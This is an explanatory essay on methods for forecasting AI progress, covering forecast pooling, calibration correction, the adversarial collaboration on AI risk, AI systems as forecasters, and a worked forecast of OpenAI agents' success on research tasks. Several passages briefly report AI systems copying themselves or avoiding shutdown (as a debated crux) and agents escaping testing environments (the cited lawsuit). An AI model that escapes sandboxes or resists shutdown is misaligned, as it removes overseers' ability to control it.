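Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) tested whether people estimate a quantity better by multiplying estimates of its parts. This helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. The method is therefore well suited to estimating an AI company's total computing power in 2029, but not to predicting next month's score on a benchmark with a clear trend.

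The way a forecaster divides a question can raise or lower the probability they give. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found that people estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Listing many ways AI might take over a job can inflate a forecast in the same way.

Listing many requirements can make a forecast too low. Suppose a forecaster names seven things that must happen before an agent can run a payroll office and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives 21%. But success on the first few would usually make the rest more likely, and the office might find a way around one of them. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 48%. The forecaster should estimate each probability assuming the previous steps succeeded, then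 compare the product with a direct estimate.

No good experiment has tested this method on AI questions. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who first thought about individual jobs gave much later dates, which hints at how the method might work, but nobody yet knows which dates are more accurate.

### Choosing a remedy without overcorrecting

People who have learned to expect exponential growth can easily forecast it where it's impossible. Epoch AI calculated that the highest attainable average score on RE-Bench was about 1.82, yet some respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast higher scores. Correcting for a tendency to underestimate growth didn't help them without also checking the maximum score.

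Correcting for the same error several times can also distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of next year. They multiply it by 1.5 three times, once because people underestimate exponential growth, once because past forecasts were too low, and once because AI is speeding up research, and get 81 hours. But past forecasts were too low partly because people underestimated growth, and a forecast based on a recent trend already includes some of the speed-up, so the forecaster may have corrected for the same error three times.

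To choose a remedy, a forecaster should first look at the errors in past forecasts of the same target that covered a similar period and came from similar forecasters. If those errors are in both directions, the forecaster should widen the interval and keep the central estimate. If most are in one direction, the forecaster should find the likely cause and redo the forecast with a remedy for it.

| Kind of forecast | Usual error in the record | Remedy to try | Risk of overcorrection |
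|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores several years ahead, by general forecasters | Too low | Start from the latest score and calculate the trend with a doubling time or in log-odds | Projecting past the test's ceiling |
| Benchmark scores one year ahead, by close followers of AI | Small and in both directions | Check the starting value and consider reasons for a higher and a lower result | Adding an upward correction that the record doesn't support |
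| AI companies' revenue one year ahead | Too low | Update the starting figure and calculate growth explicitly | Assuming that an exceptional year will repeat |
| Time that AI saves on one's own work | Too high | Compare measured times, not impressions | Applying an old measurement to newer tools |
| Replacement of a whole occupation | Too early | List the untested parts of the job and use the delays in similar deployments | Assuming that a slow past case sets the pace for easily checked work |

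Two forecasts by the same bank can need correcting in opposite directions. Suppose its managers see an agent settle a customer's complaint perfectly and forecast that agents will handle 60% of complaints without staff by 2028. Similar forecasts have usually been too early, so the managers should ask how many attempts the demonstration took and list what else complaint handlers do. A chart of exponential progress would reinforce their mistake. Suppose the bank's technology team also predicts that scores on a document-reading test will rise from 40% to just 45% in three years because the remaining documents look difficult. That team should see the chart, along with an estimate of how many of the test's answers are wrong.

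## Combining forecasters and correcting their calibration

Pooling several people's forecasts cancels some of the errors that differ between them, but not errors they all share, such as the 2022 forecasts for AI benchmarks, which were too low from both superforecasters and experts. Pooling therefore works best when the forecasters are likely to make different mistakes, and someone still has to check the group's record for shared ones.

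### Whom to ask

Experts' professions are a poor guide to which of them will disagree. The experts in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The 2022 tournament also doesn't settle whether to ask experts or superforecasters, because experts were more accurate on AI questions but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

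Combining forecasts helps more when the forecasters know different things. For a forecast about AI agents in accounting, an organiser could ask someone who builds such agents and someone who runs an accounts office, because each has seen failures that the other hasn't. Five researchers who follow the same benchmark charts would add much less.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that an agent will pass some test by 2028 at 10%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 33% and the median is 30%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0714, and its cube root is 0.415. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.415/1.415, or about 29%. Averaging the three log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives the same answer.

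With these forecasts the choice of rule hardly matters. It matters a great deal when one forecast is extreme:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 33% | 30% | 29% |
| 10%, 30%, 95% | 45% | 30% | 49% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 60% | 30% | 30% | 8% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, so it works well for a large crowd in which some people have misread the question or typed the wrong number. A forecast near 0% or 100% strongly affects the geometric mean of odds, which helps if the forecaster has decisive information but hurts if they wrote 0.1% to mean "very unlikely".

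The geometric mean also has a theoretical advantage when new evidence changes everyone's odds by the same factor, because it gives the same result whether forecasters update before or after pooling. If the evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean gives 45% either way, while the ordinary mean gives 46% if they update first and 50% if they pool first. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling matches what a Bayesian would conclude by treating each person's opinion as evidence. Under standard assumptions, averaging probabilities can't do this except in trivial cases.

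The geometric mean of odds has also performed slightly better in practice. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. All three methods gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting helped more than changing the method.

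The mean is the right choice when the forecasts come from rival models, only one of which can be correct, as in the mixture of three fitting windows for METR's time horizon. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean and gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to have the right model, the chance is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

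The choice between the mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds can change a decision. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of a $5 million loss, another gives 0.1%, and preventing the loss costs $100,000. Prevention is worth buying under the mean, which implies an expected loss of about $250,000, but not under the geometric mean of odds, which implies about $52,000. Before choosing a rule, the organiser has to decide whether the experts have different evidence or incompatible views of how the world works.

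### Moving the pooled forecast away from 50%

A pooled forecast is often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) attributes part of this to the ends of the probability scale. Someone whose best estimate is 97% can err upwards by at most three points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards the middle.

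The other reason is that forecasters may hold different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Any of the pooling rules above gives 70%. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three had found the same piece, 70% would be correct.

To correct for this, the organiser can raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which forecasters call extremizing. In the example, a power of 3 is right if the evidence is entirely separate and a power of 1 if it is entirely shared. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule of this kind on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 people. The rule had the best Brier score of the methods compared.

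Later evidence is less favourable to extremizing. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score by only 0.001 and worsened the score under a rule that punishes confident errors more heavily. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the power is an extra number for the analyst to choose, and that it can easily be fitted too closely to past questions. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, because their forecasts have already converged and are probably close to the best available.

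A correction can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that the forecast should move away from the prior probability, which is not always towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. Suppose the prior from past cases is 10%, and two people with separate evidence each say 30%. Each person's evidence raises the probability, and combining it gives about 62%. Squaring the odds of 30% instead lowers the forecast to about 16%.

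Extremizing is poorly suited to forecasts of AI capability, since most forecasters see the same benchmark results and have often made the same mistake. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and all four happened. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would have lowered a 9.7% forecast to 3.4%. Unless a long record shows that a group's AI forecasts are too close to 50%, the organiser should leave the pooled forecast unchanged.

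### Weighting experts by tested calibration

Equal weighting gives a careless forecaster as much influence as a careful one. The classical model, developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, instead sets each expert's weight by testing them. The analyst asks experts for 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of quantities from their field, including some whose values the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't.

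The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them. With N test questions, pᵢ for these expected shares and sᵢ for the actual shares, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks up how often a well-calibrated expert would get a value at least that high by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the calibration score. The analyst then multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. The table uses three invented experts and 20 test questions.

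| Expert | Answers in the four ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 51% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 48% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest intervals, but 8 of the 20 answers fall outside them, so C has almost no influence. Analysts usually give no weight at all to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The pooled forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

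Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) compared ways of combining about 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. Combining the experts' distributions, weighted by performance, and taking the median improved point predictions by 65% over averaging the experts' medians. With equal weights, the improvement was 46%, so much of the gain came from pooling whole distributions and the rest from weighting by performance.

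Few AI forecasters have taken such a test, and a good one is hard to write. Experts may already know last year's benchmark scores, so the analyst has to use results due in the next few months. Performance on those questions may not carry over to longer forecasts. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines soon were no better at predicting next year's benchmarks than people who expected them later. Weights based on short-term benchmark questions are therefore much better suited to forecasting next year's scores than to forecasting automation in 2031.

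### Discussion between rounds

Discussion can reveal that people disagree because they read the question differently. In the earlier example, the person who said 60% might have assumed that the agent could use any harness, while the person who said 10% assumed that it had to use a minimal one. Once they agree on the harness, their forecasts might move to 40% and 25% without either person learning anything new about AI.

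Discussion can also make everyone follow the first confident speaker. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, reduces this risk by keeping the estimates anonymous. Each person privately writes down a forecast and their reasons. The organiser circulates these without names, and everyone then makes a second private forecast. Some later versions add an open discussion between the two rounds.

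*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people should forecast alone, in teams or through prediction markets. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that volunteers randomly assigned to teams forecast geopolitical events more accurately than those who worked alone. After a thorough discussion, team members share most of their evidence, so there is much less reason to extremize their combined forecast.

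### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 people concerned about AI were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

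For eight weeks, the sceptical and concerned participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk.

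As noted in the previous section, the two groups' medians moved little, ending at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had moved. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

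The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI would eventually arrive. Their median probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow, and their median years for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They gave similar chances of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities were not strong cruxes, so rapid benchmark gains alone may not bring the groups together.

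Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Discussion can still change beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scientists had run new studies together, while the participants in the AI project mostly had to rely on arguments about events decades away. Discussing a benchmark result due next year might change beliefs more, because participants can inspect the failures and soon see who was right.

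The project also shows when not to pool forecasts. The mean of the groups' final medians is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. Neither figure describes what a typical member of either group believed, so it is better to report both groups' forecasts and explain why they differ.

### LEAP and the vote shares reported as probabilities

At LEAP's first release, its panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it reweights to represent the US population.

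For most quantities, LEAP collects a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and a written explanation from each forecaster. For example, Murphy and colleagues report that experts' median forecasts for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 were 9% at the 25th percentile and 18% at the 50th. A typical expert thus saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

The spread of the experts' medians shows how much the experts disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast interval, which should include both. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement and individual uncertainty contribute about equally to the total variation. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, an interval that includes both is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as one that includes only one.

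The reporting error mentioned in the previous section involved a different kind of question. Respondents predicted what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress best matched reality. Asking about the panel's later opinion gives a vague question a definite resolution rule. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which the institute first reported as probabilities rather than predicted shares.

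An expert who answers 23% could be sure that "rapid" will not win a majority, or could see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. A scenario can also be the closest of the three to what happens without coming true in every detail.

The corrected report, from November 2025, says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Forecasts that used the original figure as a probability should drop it, because no formula can recover a probability from the average share. LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores and work hours don't have this problem.

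### Detecting and correcting miscalibration

Suppose a forecaster has given an 80th percentile for each of ten benchmark scores. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about two results should come in higher. Six do. For independent questions, the chance of six or more is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10

or about 0.6%. C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. This looks like strong evidence that the forecaster expects too little.

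But AI questions are seldom independent, since one strong model can raise all ten scores. Suppose one year in four is a fast year. Each result has a 60% chance of exceeding the forecaster's 80th percentile in a fast year and a 6.7% chance in other years. The average is still 20%, so the forecaster is well calibrated over many years. But the chance that six or more results exceed the 80th percentile in any given year is now about 16%. With this much correlation, ten questions give about as much information on calibration as 2.5 independent ones. The correlation in a real set of questions is usually unknown, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges for the cruxes in its adversarial collaboration.

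A forecaster with such a record should therefore correct only part of the apparent error. If 60% of results exceed the stated 80th percentile, that point is really the 40th percentile. On the normal curve, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median and the 40th is 0.25 below it, so the full correction would raise the forecasts by about 1.1 standard deviations.

To decide how much of this correction to apply, the forecaster can treat their earlier confidence in their calibration as equal to evidence from some number of independent questions. Five is reasonable for someone with little record. The new results count as 2.5 questions, so they get a weight of 2.5/(2.5 + 5), or one third. Suppose the next forecast is a time horizon with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The full correction, made on a logarithmic scale, would raise the median to 47 hours. A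 third of it raises the median to 30 hours and the 80th percentile to 50.

If the misses fall on both sides, the forecaster should widen the interval without moving its centre. Suppose only half of the results fall inside intervals meant to contain 80%. For normal distributions, the intervals would have to be 1.9 times as wide to contain 80%. Making a third of that correction, again on a logarithmic scale, widens them by about 24%.

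For yes-or-no questions, the usual correction is a straight line in log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A positive value of a raises every forecast, and a value of b below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%. Suppose events to which someone gave a 90% chance happen 75% of the time, and events to which they gave a 10% chance happen 25% of the time. Setting b to 0.5 would fully correct these forecasts. Going a third of the way would mean setting b to 0.83, which turns 90% into 86%. Extremizing uses the same formula with b above 1 and a set to zero.

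*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared recalibrating forecasts before and after pooling them. The best of the simpler models recalibrated each person's forecasts, then averaged them in log-odds. It beat a simple average on 86% of the questions, and its Brier score was 26.7% better. The gains can be much smaller. Metaculus (2026) reports that recalibration improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. With only a dozen resolved questions, the fitted values of a and b would mostly reflect luck, and the forecaster should check that any correction improves forecasts on later questions before relying on it.

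### AI systems as forecasters

The pool can also include AI systems. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for these systems, automatically generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Systems may search for news and combine several models.

In mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test comparing its accuracy with that of superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the test didn't detect a difference, but this doesn't establish that they are equally accurate.

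Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to how people interpreted ForecastBench before the parity announcement. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a response to a LEAP report of February 2026, points out that the superforecasters answered questions only once, in 2024, and that AI systems now answer different ones. Comparing them therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The benchmark also tests many systems, so one may pass by luck. If each of 20 independent systems had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

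Good Judgment also argued that many questions favour systems that can process a lot of data, and noted that superforecasters still had a large lead on market questions. Cassi's later result weakens that argument. The objection to the 2024 baseline still stands, and the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

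Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a set of AI systems answered 99 questions, and the systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' pooled forecasts with those of a team of leading AI systems. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

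The same tournament supports choosing forecasters before pooling their forecasts. The best AI system scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten leading systems scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker systems. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best.

None of these results shows that AI systems are good at forecasting AI progress. Artificial intelligence is one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament and has no separate score. One sample question asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March, which is about a company's plans rather than what its models can do. The questions also resolved within months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2029. Even if AI systems matched superforecasters, that would be a modest achievement in forecasting AI benchmarks, given how badly superforecasters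 predicted them in 2022.

The instructions Metaculus gives its own systems are also a reason to expect low forecasts, because they include a reminder that good forecasters favour the status quo since the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most political questions, but for a benchmark whose best score has doubled in a year it could reproduce the usual human error of underestimating progress. Someone who wants an AI system's forecast of AI progress should remove the reminder, supply the latest scores and test the system on AI questions that resolve after it has answered them.

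Testing on questions that have already resolved is less reliable, because the answer may be in the model's training data or in search results. Several forecasts from systems built on the same model should count as little more than one forecast in the pool, since they are likely to share that model's mistakes.

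## A forecast worked from start to finish

What share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks will OpenAI's agents complete without human help in October 2027, by the company's own measure? As of late November 2026, when this forecast is made, OpenAI has published two comparable figures, 13% for March 2026 and 35% for October 2026.

### Resolution rule

The forecaster writes the rule before calculating anything, so that a favourite projection can't influence it.

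1. The answer is OpenAI's estimate, for October 2027, of how often agents succeed without human intervention on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI must publish it by 31 March 2028. If it publishes only a chart, read the value to the nearest percentage point.
2. If there is no figure for October, use the nearest month from August to December 2027. If two months are equally near, use the earlier one.
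3. If OpenAI changes its method but also gives a figure for October 2026 under the new method, add the gain in log-odds between the two new figures to the log-odds of 35%. For example, new figures of 28% and 64% are a gain of 1.52, which gives an answer of 71%.
4. If OpenAI changes its method without restating October 2026, or publishes nothing suitable by the deadline, the question is void and nobody scores it.

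The last two rules matter because OpenAI already changed its method once, between September and November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company said it would keep tracking signs that AI is speeding up AI development, but gave no date for another update. But OpenAI also argues that the law should require every AI lab to publish such indicators, so it would look inconsistent if it stopped publishing its own. A 30% chance that the question ends up void seems reasonable, and the forecast applies only if the question stays valid.

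Anthropic's 26% figure can't substitute. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude, its own model. OpenAI instead measures success on the tasks its researchers chose to delegate.

### Four projections

The rise from 13% to 35% in seven months is a gain of 1.28 in log-odds, from −1.90 to −0.62. October 2027 is another twelve months away.

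| Assumption | Arithmetic | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 | 35% |
| Straight line in percentage points | 35 + 12 × (35 − 13)/7 = 35 + 37.7 | 73% |
| Log-odds, same pace | −0.62 + 12 × 1.28/7 = −0.62 + 2.20 = 1.58 | 83% |
| Log-odds, half the pace | −0.62 + 1.10 = 0.48 | 62% |

The first projection would come true only if progress stopped just after the success rate had nearly tripled. The straight line implies that progress in log-odds continues at about 73% of its past pace, a figure nobody would choose deliberately. The forecaster starts from 83%, which assumes the measured pace continues, and gives a separate reason for each departure from it.

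### Adjustments

The size of every adjustment in this table is a judgement.

| Reason | Change in log-odds | Forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value: same pace | – | 83% |
| Only two readings | −0.4 | 76% |
| Changes in what researchers delegate | −0.3 | 71% |
| How success was judged | −0.1 | 69% |
| Possible pauses in training | −0.1 | 66% |
| Faster progress from AI-assisted research | +0.2 | 71% |

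The forecast rests on only two readings, and small errors in them would change the result a great deal. If the true rates were 16% and 32%, the projection would be 69%, and if they were 10% and 38%, it would be 92%. Those errors could go either way, but the results on OpenAI's shorter tasks are a reason to adjust downwards. If success on two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising at its past pace, it would reach 84% in October 2027, only one percentage point above the projection for tasks twice as long, which will probably remain clearly harder. The forecaster therefore uses the pace of the shorter tasks for both, a gain of 1.80 a year instead of 2.20.

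**Delegation.** Some of the past gain probably came from researchers learning which tasks agents handle well, and they can't learn that twice. Researchers are also giving agents far more to do. Agents' running time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, according to Infobae. The next tasks researchers hand over will include many they have kept for themselves, often because they doubted an agent could do them. The adjustment would be wrong if most of the growth came from easy work such as monitoring training runs.

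**How success was judged.** Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%. A ceiling of 95% would lower the 83% projection to 80%, or by about 0.2 in log-odds. But if OpenAI still uses an AI agent to judge success, it may overrate newer models. The question is about the company's own figure, so overrating would raise the answer, and the forecaster adds back 0.1.

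When a company restricts one model, it can move compute to others. On 7 August, after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI reports that increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. The pace from March to October already includes this disruption, so only further or longer pauses call for an adjustment.

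One might come from the courts, where California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. A one-in-four chance of losing three months of progress, at 0.15 a month, lowers the forecast by 0.11.

**AI-assisted research.** The pace since March already includes the help that agents gave OpenAI's researchers, so the forecaster allows only for agents becoming more helpful than they were in 2026.

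There are some signs that they are. Researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited key insights to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae. TechRadar reports that agents have cut the time it takes to test experimental tools from several days to one.

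The case for a much larger increase is weaker. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. An adjustment of 0.2 speeds up the year's progress by about 11%.

Past forecasts have tended to be too low, but the forecaster doesn't raise this one any further to compensate, because it already starts from the latest figure and the recent trend.

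### Median and interval

The adjusted log-odds are 0.88, so the median is 71%. For the interval, the forecaster judges how far each source of error could typically move the result in log-odds:

- 0.4 for errors in the two readings, equivalent to about two percentage points in each
- 0.5 for changes in the pace of improvement
- 0.4 for delegation
- 0.2 for how success is judged
- 0.2 for pauses

If these errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.65, or 0.81. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side, from −0.15 to 1.91 in log-odds. **The forecast is 71%, with an 80% interval from 46% to 87%.** The forecast implies about a 14% chance that the figure will be below 50% and a 3% chance that it will be below the current 35%.

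### Two readers who would disagree

A reader can accept most of this calculation and still expect a much lower figure by giving more weight to present limitations, or a higher one by trusting the trend more. All three rows below use the same adjustments for delegation, judging and pauses, and the same standard deviation.

| Reader | Yearly gain in log-odds | Adjustment for AI-assisted research | Median | 80% interval |
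|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more weight to limitations | 1.10 | +0.2 | 54% | 30% to 77% |
| Central forecast | 1.80 | +0.2 | 71% | 46% to 87% |
| Gives more weight to the trend | 2.20 | +0.6 | 84% | 66% to 94% |

The first reader expects improvement at half the past pace, and that alone causes the 17-point difference from the central forecast. One argument for the slower pace is that Naam found slow growth at 80% success. Another is that agents still usually fail at writing code to run models for users and at building training environments. If such work makes up most of the remaining failures, much of the easy improvement may be over. OpenAI's researchers also complained in interviews about agents' research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

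The reader who trusts the trend uses the full measured pace and expects agents to speed up research more. Each of these choices adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at not far below 50%. Such a system would presumably complete nearly every feasible task of four to eight hours. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI will be using such a system by October 2027 can't consistently accept the central forecast, which gives only a 10% chance of a figure above 87%.

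### What should move the forecast by spring 2027

The most useful new evidence would be another measurement by the same method. If the log-odds rise steadily towards the central forecast, the figure for April 2027 should be about 53%.

| Reading for April 2027 | Difference from expected log-odds | New median for October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.54 | 58% |
| 53% | 0 | 71% |
| 65% | +0.49 | 80% |

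The forecaster shifts the October forecast by the same amount in log-odds as the April surprise. This is a compromise between doubling the shift, which would be right if the pace had changed for good, and not shifting at all, which would be right if the surprise were random error in the reading. If success on each type of task has barely changed, the surprise probably comes from a different mix of tasks, and half the shift is enough. A reading of 53% would leave the median at 71% but narrow the 80% interval to roughly 53% to 84%.

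Without a new reading, the forecaster can use OpenAI's internal capability index, which has been rising by 16.4 points a year. If the index has grown by more than 24 points a year since October, the median should rise to 75%, and if it has grown by less than 10, the median should fall to 66%. These adjustments are small because the index summarises benchmarks, which may improve faster than research work does. The forecaster shouldn't add them to an adjustment based on a new reading, because both reflect progress in the same models.

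A three-month halt to OpenAI's training of new agents would lower the median to 63%, with the full three months of lost progress replacing the original allowance for pauses. A restriction on a single model should lower the median much less, given how quickly OpenAI moved its computing power in August.

News about publication should change the chance that the question is void, but not the median. If OpenAI reports again by the end of April using the same method, the chance should fall from 30% to 15%. If it has published nothing by then, the chance should rise to about 45%.

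### Jobs and research without people

A result of 71% would apply only to tasks of a certain length that researchers had chosen to hand over. It would not mean that agents did 71% of OpenAI's research, or that the company needed 71% fewer researchers.

Hiring can continue while agents improve. Between January and September 2026, the working time OpenAI's records attribute to safety and alignment research grew by 77%, partly because of new hires. Agents can also create work for the people who check their output. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.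 The forecast can't test his claim because it contains no information about what employers will do.

It is equally weak evidence about research done without people. If an agent had a 71% chance of completing each task and nobody repaired its failures, it would complete ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Agents can recover from some failures, but someone also has to choose the tasks and notice when a project isn't working.

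*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a more direct test of these abilities. Agents were given six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed these reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the credits unspent.

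Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer agents may do better. But an agent could complete most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that people set for it and still fail in these ways. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, so reaching it would not show that agents can do research alone.
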